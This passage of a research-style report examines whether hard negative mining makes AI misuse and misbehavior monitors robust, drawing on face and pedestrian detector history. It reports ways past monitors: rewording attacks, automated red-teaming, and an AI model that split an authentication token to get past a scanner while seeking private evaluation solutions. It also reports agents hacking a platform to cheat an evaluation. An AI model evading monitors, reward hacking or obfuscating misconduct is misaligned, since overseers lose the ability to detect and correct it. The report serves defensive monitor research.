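# Hard negative mining and the robustness of AI monitors against evasion

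## What a monitor does and who tries to evade it

Hard negative mining is a way to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into those to flag and those to let through. The developer trains the classifier, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains it again with those examples included. Computer vision researchers used this loop to build reliable detectors of faces and pedestrians. AI companies now use similar loops to train classifiers that monitor AI systems, especially large language models such as Claude, Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT. These models write text and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer.

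A classifier monitor is a trained model that scores the prompts, outputs, actions or internal activations of an AI system and flags those it classifies as harmful. A misuse monitor targets users who seek harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack. A misbehavior monitor targets the AI system's own unwanted actions, such as cheating on a task or deceiving its operator. Unlike pedestrians, who do not change how they walk to get past a camera, users change their wording to get past a monitor, and a model's behavior can also shift. It is therefore an open question how far the success of pedestrian detectors carries over to monitors.

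### What a monitor reads

The simplest monitor reads only the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind at Google DeepMind that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A prompt monitor can act before the model starts to answer, but some harm is visible only when the prompt and answer are read together. In its account of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic describes users who got the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that read nothing else. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half but required 50% more computation.

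When the monitored model is an agent, which works through many steps with tools such as a command line, the monitor can also read its log of actions. A single action may reveal little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident in which an internal model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and put them back together at runtime, so that the token never appeared in one piece. OpenAI responded to such incidents with a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions.

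The last kind of input is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token (a small piece of text) before it produces any output. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes these numbers as input. A basic linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products, and averages the result over all the tokens. One harmful paragraph in a very long prompt barely changes this average. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts with probes that use the highest token score instead.

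Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model already computes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a far larger model from the company Reflection AI, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It scores every token as the conversation proceeds. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra processor for the probe, Beam's output slowed by 0.6%. A text monitor, which is a second language model that reads the conversation, needs much more compute to run at every step.

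### From a score to a flag

The monitor gives whatever it reads a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags anything that scores above it.

Positives are the things a monitor should flag, such as a request for help with malware, and negatives are everything else. Recall is the share of positives that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so a recall figure means very little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Alfano and colleagues, for example, set their threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of harmless agent sessions. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test sessions, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. They had chosen harmless sessions that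 were hard to tell from harmful ones, so the false positive rate on everyday traffic would presumably be lower than 5%.

Systems respond to a monitor's flag in different ways. Some block the answer or steer the model towards a safe one. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Other monitors check logs only after the agent has acted, and a person reviews what they flag. This limits the damage from false alarms, but a correct flag may come too late to prevent harm.

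Many developers put a second monitor behind the first, an arrangement known as a cascade. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts that score above the upper one are flagged, and those in between go to a language model for a decision. The language model handled fewer than 10% of prompts, yet the two monitors together missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. Anthropic's version sends everything its probe flags to a stronger classifier. Because a first-stage flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, Anthropic can tolerate more false positives at that stage. In both designs, the stronger monitor never receives anything the probe scored as safe, so an attack that evades the probe evades the whole cascade.

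### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on both the monitor and how common positives are, and it can be very low when they are rare.

Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
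| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Of about 1,090 flags, 90 are right, so precision is about 8%. In general, if p is the share of exchanges that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

When p is tiny, precision depends mostly on F. Perfect recall would add ten true flags to the example and raise precision only to about 9%. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false flags and raise precision to about 15%. Anthropic reports refusing 0.05% of harmless queries during one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that rate is realistic. A probe that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary traffic would produce about 50,000 false flags per million exchanges, too many to review by hand. A second stage would have to clear 49 of every 50 to get back to the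 thousand in the table.

Recall is also hard to measure because harmful exchanges are rare. The ten harmful exchanges the monitor missed are among almost a million it let through. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would most likely find none of the ten. Developers therefore tend to estimate recall on attacks they have collected or written themselves, and the estimate holds for real traffic only to the extent that real attacks resemble those.

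### Hard negatives and hard positives

A hard negative is a negative example that the current classifier wrongly flags or nearly flags. For a face detector, it might be a patch of wallpaper with two dark spots above a line. For a cyber-misuse monitor, it might be an administrator's request for help scanning her own network.

Cybersecurity has many such cases. Alfano and colleagues classify writing a patch as always harmless, stealing credentials as always harmful, and network scanning and penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break in) as harmful only when the purpose is harmful. Two requests can therefore share nearly all their words even though one is harmful and the other is not.

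A hard positive is a positive that the current classifier misses or nearly misses. The answer about "food flavorings" was a hard positive for a classifier that read only outputs. Hard negatives and hard positives are both useful for training, the first to make the classifier flag less and the second to make it flag more.

"Hard negative" can mean different things in different fields. Some security papers use it for a missed attack, presumably because the classifier labeled the attack negative. Kramár and colleagues use the older sense, in which hard negatives are harmless prompts that a probe should not flag. This report always calls a missed attack a hard positive.

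### Monitors in use in 2026

Misuse monitors run in ordinary commercial AI services. Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini, and work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes' design. Anthropic has run a cascade of a probe and a stronger classifier on live Claude traffic.

Misbehavior monitors have spread mostly inside AI laboratories, where agents have access to company code and machines. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes at layer 0, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. OpenAI also monitors models during training, according to its *How we measure alignment* (2026). For external products, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats misuse and misalignment together as risks to protect against at scale.

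In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call AI monitors the main oversight of agents that developers deploy internally, and add that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. Outside the large laboratories, the interpretability company Goodfire has built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) opens with an incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

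### Two opponents

An adaptive opponent is a user or model that changes its behavior in response to the monitor. Users and models adapt in different ways.

A user can try one wording after another until something passes, using each refusal as a hint, while the monitor stays unchanged. Developers imitate this by red-teaming, which means making authorized attempts to defeat a system to find its weaknesses, and they have automated much of it. Alfano and colleagues' red-teaming program sends messages to Beam, checks the replies, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. They gave it 100 harmful objectives and held Beam's defenses fixed. With 30 queries per objective it achieved half of them, and with 256 it achieved 84%. An older automated method, PAIR, needed 131 queries per objective to reach half. An ordinary user cannot return to earlier points in a conversation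 as freely, but can always start a new one.

Such a search affects how to interpret test results. Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam and counted an attack as blocked if their probe flagged it. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but attackers in a replay cannot notice the probe and try something else.

A model can come to evade a monitor without intending to or searching for a way to do it. Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward, and lowers the reward whenever a monitor raises a flag. Training then strengthens unflagged behavior, which includes both good conduct and misconduct that the monitor misses, because the reward is the same for both. Selecting among models can have the same effect without any such penalty. A developer who trains five versions of a model and releases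 the one with the fewest flags may have picked the best-behaved version or the one whose misbehavior is hardest to detect. OpenAI treats this as a current problem, and part of its October document is about monitoring agents without creating an incentive for obfuscation or evasion.

A model can also work around a check in the middle of a task, as OpenAI's model did when it split the token. It told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it was circumventing the scanner, so any monitor that read the reasoning could easily have caught it. A model would be harder to catch if training had removed such remarks but not the behavior.

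The two opponents also differ in what they can change. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible for users, who can influence activations only through the words they type. The argument is weaker for a model in training, because training changes the weights that produce the activations, and a probe fitted to the old activations may misclassify the new ones.

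People who work on monitors hold three views of what repeated mining can do against such opponents. The first is that mining makes a monitor robust, because every round removes errors until they eventually run out, much as they did in face and pedestrian detection. The second is that the comparison with faces and pedestrians fails when the opponent adapts, because the errors found so far are little help in predicting what the opponent will try next. The third is that mining never makes evasion impossible but does make it harder, by requiring more time or skill or by lowering the quality of the help that an evader ends up with.

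## How mining worked in face and pedestrian detectors

All three views draw on the same history, which begins with the face detectors of the 1990s. These detectors used a sliding window. The program cut a photograph into overlapping squares, called windows, at every position and at many sizes, and a classifier labeled each window as a face or a non-face.

To train such a classifier, a developer needs examples of both. Faces are easy to collect from portrait databases. Choosing non-faces is harder, because every patch of wall, foliage or sleeve in every photograph counts as one, and a single photograph can contain half a million. Computers of the time could not train on them all. A random sample would consist mostly of sky, pavement and other patches that look nothing like a face, which do little to help the classifier tell faces from non-faces that resemble them. Researchers turned to mining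 to select more useful examples.

### A loop in four steps

*Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (Sung and Poggio, 1994) describes a detector for upright faces seen from the front. The detector shrinks each image window to 19 by 19 pixels, evens out the lighting, and compares the result with twelve prototypes, six of faces and six of face-like patterns that are not faces. A small neural network takes the distances to these prototypes and outputs 1 for a face and 0 for anything else.

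For positives, they gathered 1,067 real faces and added mirror images and slightly rotated copies, which brought the total to 4,150. For negatives, they used a loop that they called a "boot-strap" strategy:

1. Start with a small and possibly incomplete set of non-faces.
2. Train the classifier on the current examples.
3. Run the detector on random images, collect the non-faces that it labels as faces, and add them to the training set as negatives.
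4. Return to step 2.

They ended up with 43,166 non-faces, about ten for every face. They justified the loop by arguing that each new batch steers the classifier away from its current mistakes.

They then tested the detector on two sets of new images. It found 96.3% of the faces in 301 good-quality portraits of 71 people and made 3 false detections. The harder set had 23 images with 149 faces, many of them small and in front of cluttered backgrounds. The detector found 79.9% of the faces in this set and made 5 false detections. Most of the faces it missed were in poor newspaper scans or drawings.

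Sung and Poggio did not train the classifier on randomly chosen non-faces for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this success came from mining. The closest evidence comes from the detector's six non-face prototypes, which summarize 6,189 patterns that an early version had mistaken for faces. When Sung and Poggio replaced them with six extra face prototypes, the detection rate on the harder set fell from 79.9% to 69.6%, and false detections rose from 5 to 74. The near misses clearly helped describe the boundary between faces and non-faces.

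Sung and Poggio wrote that a larger and more varied set of examples could make the system "arbitrarily robust", and that further training on misclassified patterns would easily correct both false alarms and misses. They pointed out that the same loop could also collect faces, but they used every face they could find and mined only non-faces. Their results are therefore evidence about hard negatives, and much weaker evidence about hard positives, which matter most when someone is trying to get past a monitor.

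### Eight thousand windows out of 146 million

Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1995), in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, applied the loop to a neural network whose input was the raw pixels of a 20-by-20 window. They made 15 slightly altered copies of each of nearly 1,050 faces. For negatives, they started with 1,000 images of random pixels, trained the network, and ran it on photographs of scenery that contained no faces. They then picked as many as 250 of the false detections at random, added them to the negatives, and trained the network again.

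Every detection in a photograph with no faces is an error, so these negatives needed no labeling by hand. By the end of a typical run, Rowley and colleagues had selected about 8,000 non-faces from the 146,212,178 windows in 120 photographs, or roughly one window in 18,000. Developers of monitors seldom have data in which every detection is certain to be an error, so mislabeled examples can get into their training sets.

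A single network trained this way still raised many false alarms. On a test set of 42 images with 169 faces, it found 89.9% of the faces but made 507 false detections, about 12 per image. Its false positive rate was only about one in 43,500 windows, but the average image had about 525,000 windows. False alarms add up in the same way for a monitor when harmful exchanges are rare.

Rowley and colleagues removed most of these errors by combining two networks. They trained both the same way, but with different random starting weights and a different order of scenery photographs, so the networks collected different negatives and made different errors. Counting only the detections that both networks make removes errors made by just one of them, but it also loses faces that only one finds. Rowley and colleagues also merged neighboring detections into one, because a real face usually produces several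 detections close together, while a false alarm often stands alone.

| System | Faces found | Faces missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 89.9% | 17 | 507 |
| One network, detections merged | 85.8% | 24 | 222 |
| Either of two networks, detections merged | 84.6% | 26 | 90 |
| Both networks must agree, after merging | 78.7% | 36 | 15 |
| Both networks must agree, before merging | 69.2% | 52 | 4 |

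From the top row to the bottom, false detections fall by a factor of more than 100 and missed faces triple. Much of the low false alarm rate therefore came from the steps after mining, which also reduced recall considerably. That tradeoff may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but in a misuse monitor each additional miss lets a harmful exchange through.

More mined negatives did not necessarily make a better detector. Rowley and colleagues tested their pair of networks on Sung and Poggio's harder images, in which they labeled 155 faces instead of 149. The networks found 87.1% of the faces with 15 false detections, while a version of Sung and Poggio's older detector with a simpler classifier found 81.9% with 13. Rowley and colleagues used about a fifth as many negatives but nearly four times as many face examples. Their system also had a different architecture, so it is unclear from this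 comparison which of these differences explains the higher detection rate.

### One search for pedestrians

Ten years later, *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) used mining to train a pedestrian detector. The detector measures the directions of the edges in each part of a window and scores these measurements with a linear classifier, the same kind of classifier used in the simplest probes.

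Dalal and Triggs (2005) trained a preliminary pedestrian detector using 12,180 random patches from 1,218 photographs without people as negative examples. They then searched all of these photographs for false alarms, added those to the training set, and trained again. Retraining improved their standard detector by 5% at one false alarm per 10,000 windows. Further rounds made little difference, so they did only one.

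At that setting, a photograph with 500,000 windows would still produce about 50 false alarms. Mining had stopped improving the detector while many errors remained, probably because a linear classifier can reject only so many pedestrian-like patterns before it starts to reject pedestrians as well.

### A loop with a guarantee

Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, proved that a particular version of the loop must end and that its result is as good as training on every available window. None of the earlier work had shown either.

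Their proof concerns a support vector machine, the kind of classifier that Dalal and Triggs used. It gives an example x the score f(x) = β · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is a list of measured features and β a list of learned weights. The label y is +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. Training on a set D means finding the β that minimizes

L_D(β) = ½‖β‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)),

where the sum runs over all examples in D. The first term keeps the weights small, and the constant C sets how much errors count in comparison. The expression inside the sum is the hinge loss. It is zero for a positive that scores at least 1 and for a negative that scores at most −1. Scores between −1 and 1 lie inside the margin, where even a correctly classified example adds to the loss.

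Felzenszwalb and colleagues use the margin to define which examples are hard:

- hard: y f(x) < 1
- easy: y f(x) > 1

A negative is hard if it scores above −1, even if the classifier correctly scores it below 0. An example exactly at the edge of the margin is neither hard nor easy.

The algorithm keeps a working subset of D, called the cache, and repeats four steps:

1. Find the best weights β for the cache.
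2. If the cache contains every hard example in D, stop.
3. Remove some or all of the easy examples from the cache.
4. Add examples from D, including at least one hard example that was not in the cache, and return to step 1.

*Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) suggests that the starting cache could, for example, contain all the positives and a small random sample of negatives.

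To see why the result is optimal for all of D, suppose the algorithm stops with weights β and cache S. No example outside S is hard, so all of them have zero loss, and the total loss of β is the same on D as on S. Now take any other weights β′. They do no better than β on S, because β is the best choice for S. Their loss on D is at least as large as their loss on S, because additional examples can never reduce it. In symbols:

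L_D(β′) ≥ L_S(β′) ≥ L_S(β) = L_D(β).

So training on the small cache has given the same weights as training on everything.

The algorithm must stop because the lowest loss that any weights can achieve on the cache rises in every round. The same cache therefore never comes up twice, and a finite training set has only finitely many subsets. Removing easy examples leaves the minimum unchanged. An easy example has zero loss at β, the weights that minimize the loss on the cache, and at all weights close to β, so β is still the best choice in its neighborhood. Because the problem is convex, β is then also the best choice overall. Adding a missing hard example raises the minimum, because β was the only set of weights that achieved the old minimum and it has a positive loss on the new example.

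### Ten negatives and two rounds

A toy example illustrates the algorithm with a single feature, x, which measures how face-like a window is. The training set has one face, with x = 11, and ten non-faces, with x = 0, 1, ..., 9. The classifier computes f(x) = wx + b and flags windows that score above 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, C is 1 and the penalty on large weights applies only to w. Training gives the face a score of 1 and the most face-like non-face in the cache a score of −1, and all other scores lie on the straight line through these two points.

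The cache starts with the face and non-faces 0 and 1, so the first classifier is f(x) = (x − 6)/5. The table shows the score of each non-face at each stage.

| Non-face | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mining | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| After round 1 | −4.5 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
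| After round 2 | −10 | −9 | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Before mining, the classifier wrongly flags non-faces 7, 8 and 9. Non-faces 2 to 9 score above −1, so they are hard. In round 1 the developer drops the easy non-face 0 and adds two hard ones at random, say 4 and 7. Retraining gives f(x) = (x − 9)/2.

There are now no false alarms, so a loop that collects only outright errors would add nothing more. But non-faces 8 and 9 are still inside the margin. In round 2 the developer drops 1 and 4, which are now easy, and adds 8 and 9. Retraining gives f(x) = x − 10. No non-face is hard any longer, so the algorithm stops. Training on all ten at once would have given the same classifier, because only non-face 9, the one closest to the face, affects the result. The minimum loss rose from 0.02 to 0.125 and then to 0.5, as the proof requires.

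Mining moved the classifier's flagging threshold from x = 6 to x = 10. Suppose a new photograph contains an unusual face, perhaps one with dark glasses, at x = 9.5. The first classifier would have scored it 0.7 and flagged it, but the final classifier scores it −0.5 and misses it. The final classifier is optimal for the eleven training examples, but they included no face like this one. The final classifier would also wrongly flag a new non-face at x = 10.5.

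### What the guarantee depends on

The proof requires a finite set D that stays the same while the algorithm runs, and its conclusion applies only to D. New kinds of examples may turn up later, whether by chance or because an opponent invents them, and the old optimum may not classify them well.

Convexity is the other condition, and the actual detector of Felzenszwalb and colleagues did not fully meet it. They modeled a person as a rough outline plus several parts, such as a head and a shoulder, that can shift a little. Their training images had a box around each person but no labels for the parts. The positions of the parts are therefore hidden variables, and the detector scores a window by the best arrangement it can find:

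f(x) = max over z of β · Φ(x, z),

where z stands for the positions of the parts.

The loss of a negative is convex because it rises with f(x), which is the maximum of several linear functions. The loss of a positive falls as f(x) rises, so it is not convex in general. Fixing one arrangement of parts for each positive makes the problem convex again. Felzenszwalb and colleagues therefore alternated between choosing the best-scoring arrangement for every positive and holding those arrangements fixed while they mined negatives and retrained. The guarantee covers the mining in each pass, but the whole procedure reaches only a local optimum, and they warn that careless initialization can produce a bad model.

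In practice, even the guaranteed part of training did not fully meet the guarantee's conditions. Training ran for a fixed number of mining rounds instead of waiting for the stopping rule, and it filled the cache only up to a memory limit. The detector still worked well without the full guarantee, with the best score in 9 of the 20 object categories of the 2008 PASCAL benchmark.

Even an optimal classifier makes errors if some non-faces have the same features as some faces, because no choice of weights can separate them. Dalal and Triggs may already have had such a classifier after their first search.

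The theorem does not cover the neural networks of the 1990s or monitors built on language models, because their training is not convex. Training a linear probe with logistic loss, a common choice, is convex, but easy examples keep a small positive loss. Leaving them out therefore shifts the optimum slightly, and the equality that the proof relies on holds only approximately.

### Mining within the training step

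Mining also worked with deep neural networks. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a face detector that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them. Background regions can outnumber faces by 100 to 1, so such detectors were usually trained on a random selection with three background regions per face. Wan and colleagues trained the detector once, collected its false alarms on the training images, and trained it again with these included in the selection. After this single round of mining, the detector clearly outperformed the same network trained without mining on a benchmark of 5,171 faces. It remained weaker on small faces, which they attributed to the low resolution of the features it used, a problem that more negatives would not solve.

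Later methods dropped the separate search. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick introduced online hard example mining in 2016. It computes the loss of every candidate region in the current images and updates the network only on the regions with the highest loss. Focal loss, introduced by Lin and colleagues in 2017, keeps all the examples but gives the easy ones less weight. If p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, the loss is −(1 − p)^γ log p. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, and one at p = 0.1 keeps 81%. Both methods reselect or reweight examples as the network changes, but they can use only the images in the training set.

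### Faces with covered eyes

Both early face detectors had trouble with faces whose eyes were not visible. Sung and Poggio report that theirs missed a man wearing an opaque metal visor because he looked so unlike the faces in the training set. Rowley and colleagues tested this more systematically by replacing one small square of each test window with random noise, counting the errors, and repeating this for every square. Noise over the eyes caused the most errors, followed by noise over the nose and then the mouth. Their detector rarely found a face when both eyes were covered.

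The remedy would have been more training faces with covered eyes. More non-faces could not have fixed the problem, because hard negatives narrow the range of patterns that the classifier accepts, and as the toy example shows, this can make an unusual face harder to detect. Rowley and colleagues explain another miss similarly, saying that babies with their fingers in their mouths were rare in the training data. Such cases are coverage gaps, kinds of positives that occur in use but are absent from the training examples, and in photographs they arise by accident.

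### How many negatives were enough

Research on detectors also suggests that mining reaches diminishing returns quickly. In *Training deformable part models with decorrelated features*, Girshick and Malik (2013) asked how many negative images a detector needs. They trained a pedestrian detector like Dalal and Triggs's, varied the number of photographs available for mining, and measured average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into one number.

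Average precision was 29.6% with 2 photographs and varied greatly with the choice of photographs. It rose to 67.4% with 8 and 76.2% with 64, but only to 80% with the full set of 1,218. An earlier method had reached 75% without hard negatives, using only general statistics about what backgrounds look like.

Hard negatives seem to have mattered more on the more difficult PASCAL benchmark. Girshick and Malik got an average of 18.0% without any negatives and 34.5% with about 2,300 negative images per category, although the two detectors also differed in how they fitted the parts. Just 200 images gave 32.3%. Girshick and Malik concluded that researchers often waste a lot of time searching excessively large image sets.

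All of these images came from the same collections as the test images, so the curve shows how quickly a detector learns the backgrounds in one collection. A detector in use will encounter other backgrounds. The flattening therefore doesn't establish that a modest amount of mining catches most of the fixable errors in use, although someone who believes that mining leads to robustness may interpret it that way.

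Benenson, Mathias and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking the strongest rigid detector*, wanted 5,000 new hard negatives in each round of mining, but one of their pedestrian detectors produced fewer false alarms than that on the training photographs. They took this as a sign that they needed a richer set of negatives. A mining loop can thus run out of errors in a limited set of photographs even if the detector would make plenty of errors elsewhere.

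Their best detector made many more errors on datasets it wasn't trained on. They trained it on INRIA, where it missed 13.06% of pedestrians, averaged over a range of thresholds. By the same measure, it missed 43.90% on ETH, which was filmed on sidewalks, and 46.13% on Caltech-USA, which was filmed from a car. The change of scene doesn't account for all of this gap. A competing detector trained on Caltech-USA's own images missed 47.51% there, so those images must be difficult for detectors in general.

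### Tests on other datasets

A fairer test trains one copy of a detector on that dataset and another copy on a different dataset, then compares them on the same images. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) ran such tests on modern deep-network detectors. By then, the best detectors were close to human performance on some benchmarks.

In one study, researchers trained detectors on CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes from cities in and around Germany, and tested them on Caltech, filmed in Los Angeles. Of five detectors designed specifically for pedestrians, four made more than twice as many errors as when trained on Caltech itself. CityPersons is the more varied and crowded of the two datasets, so a small or monotonous training set cannot explain the extra errors. Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose object detector, did about as well when trained on CityPersons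 as when trained on Caltech.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the difference to researchers having designed the pedestrian detectors to suit particular benchmarks, for instance in the box shapes that the detectors consider. In a comparison that directly supports this, a general detector did better on the unfamiliar dataset without such adjustments than with them. The gains from years of work on reducing errors on one test set had partly disappeared on another.

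These results are better seen as evidence about what happens when developers look for errors, correct them and measure progress all within the same collection of images. They are not evidence against mining in particular, because Cascade R-CNN, which coped best with the change, filters out harder and harder false positives in a series of stages, much as mining does.

The training data also mattered. Every detector, including Cascade R-CNN, got much worse when it was trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. Caltech has 42,782 images but only 1,273 different people. More varied collections that included web images were far more useful. After training only on two large collections of this kind, Cascade R-CNN missed 12.8% of the pedestrians in CityPersons, compared with 11.2% after training on CityPersons itself.

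Later work has not removed the problem. In a follow-up paper, *Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) found that detectors transferred poorly even between two European datasets with similar locations and camera positions. They also tried replacing the convolutional network with a transformer, a newer type, which performed very well in general but worse when the scene changed greatly.

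*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) extends such tests to general object detection. Detectors lost the most performance when they were trained on a diverse dataset and tested in a narrow, specialized setting, and differences in how the datasets name objects did not explain the drop. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across different kinds of images, warns that progress on benchmark leaderboards can overstate real robustness. It recommends testing detectors on several types of change and checking whether their confidence scores remain reliable, because average accuracy can hide the failures that matter most in use.

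## The view that repeated mining makes a monitor robust

Pedestrian detectors often failed on new collections of photographs. People who expect repeated mining to make monitors robust can attribute this to the developers searching a fixed set of images and running out of errors to learn from. The developer of a monitor can get new errors at any time from live traffic, paid testers or a program that writes attacks. On this view, if mining continues, the remaining errors eventually become too rare and too hard to find to matter.

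Each error is also more useful for training than a random example, because it shows where the decision boundary, the line between what the classifier flags and what it lets through, is in the wrong place. And attacks share methods. If a user gets a request for malware past a monitor by writing it in classical Chinese, the same trick would probably work for a request about poisons. Both attempts belong to one attack family, a group of evasion attempts that use the same method, and a monitor that learns to recognize harmful requests in classical Chinese should catch the whole family. There may be few enough methods to work through, even though the number of possible wordings is practically infinite.

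### Turning one failure into thousands of examples

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a commercial monitor, run by the security company Sangfor on live traffic, that works on this principle. When Sangfor's security team confirms a new way of getting past the monitor, the team collects at least 30 examples. A language model then infers the rewriting rules from them and applies those rules to plain requests from ten categories of harm and to harmless requests. The harmless requests keep the monitor from learning that a style such as classical Chinese is itself a sign of harm.

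This produces about 4,000 training examples per threat, half of them harmful. The current monitor then classifies the batch, and the system shifts the training set towards whichever error the monitor makes more often, missing attacks or blocking harmless requests. When Ming and colleagues reversed this shift, the retrained monitor did worse, which supports the claim that a classifier's own errors are the best guide to what it should train on next.

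The system handles a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In its first two months as Sangfor's main way of updating the monitor, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without human help beyond confirming them. Some of these threats were new kinds of content, such as help with gambling, rather than new evasion tricks.

This is good evidence that mining can repair a known weakness quickly. However, a threat counts as dealt with once the retrained monitor does well enough on it to go back into service, which is little evidence of how the monitor will do on the next threat. The fifteen new threats in two months also suggest that errors were not yet becoming scarce.

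### From a pool to a search

The idea of generating errors instead of waiting for them predates language-model monitors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, where f is the network. They found such a change for every image they tried.

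They described hard negative mining as "close in spirit" to this search. Mining selects existing examples that the classifier gets wrong, whereas their search creates new ones, which is much more efficient than sampling at random. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) tested networks on a million slightly distorted handwritten digits, and only about 2.2% caused errors. It called the examples it generated for retraining "hard positives".

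Szegedy and colleagues also kept a pool of altered digits, continually replaced some of them with new ones made for the current network, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training data. The network's error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard method and about 1.3% for a better one. They did not report attacking the retrained network again, so the result concerns accuracy and not robustness.

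Their other experiments are more relevant to whether errors share structure. Altered digits that fooled one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or different training images. Of the digits altered to fool one network with two hidden layers, 20.3% also fooled a smaller one, while 6.6% of those altered to fool the smaller network also fooled the larger one. Stronger random noise fooled neither. Errors therefore have something in common across classifiers, but most of these altered digits fooled only the network they were made for.

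Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the whole loop as one objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. L is the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the opponent may make. For images, S usually allows each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε. E is the average over the inputs the classifier will encounter.

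The inner maximization is the attack: for each input, find the permitted change that does the most damage. The outer minimization is the training: find the weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible. Training that aims at this objective is known as adversarial training. In the same notation, ordinary mining looks for

min over θ of Σ L(θ, x, y),

where the sum runs over a fixed set D and the loop saves work by computing it only on the hard examples.

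| | Ordinary mining | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | A finite set D | All permitted versions x + δ of each training example |
| Finding the hard ones | Run the classifier on D and keep those with a high loss | Search for the δ that raises the loss most |
| Labels | Each example has its own | x + δ keeps the label of x |
| Stopping point | No hard example is left outside the cache | The worst-case loss stops falling |
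| What success covers | The examples in D | The changes in S |

The toy example with one face and ten non-faces shows what the search adds. Its final classifier had trained on the face at x = 11 and missed an unusual face at x = 9.5. Suppose the developer decides that a disguise can lower a face's x by up to 1.5, while non-faces stay as they are. The inner maximization then replaces the face at 11 with its hardest version, at 9.5. If C is large enough to rule out training errors, retraining gives f(x) = 4x − 37 and moves the threshold from 10 to 9.25. The classifier now catches every disguise within that limit, although the developer never had a photograph of one.

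The drawback is that a new non-face at x = 9.3 would now raise a false alarm. If a disguise could lower x by 2, the hardest face would have the same x as the non-face at 9, and no threshold could separate them. The result depends on how well S describes what opponents can do.

### How far the search can be trusted

If the worst-case loss in the min-max objective is close to zero for an input, no permitted change to that input can fool the classifier, including changes nobody has thought of. Ordinary mining from a fixed pool cannot give holders of this view the same assurance, since its convergence theorem covers only examples that already exist.

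The difficulty is that nobody can try every δ. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeats the step

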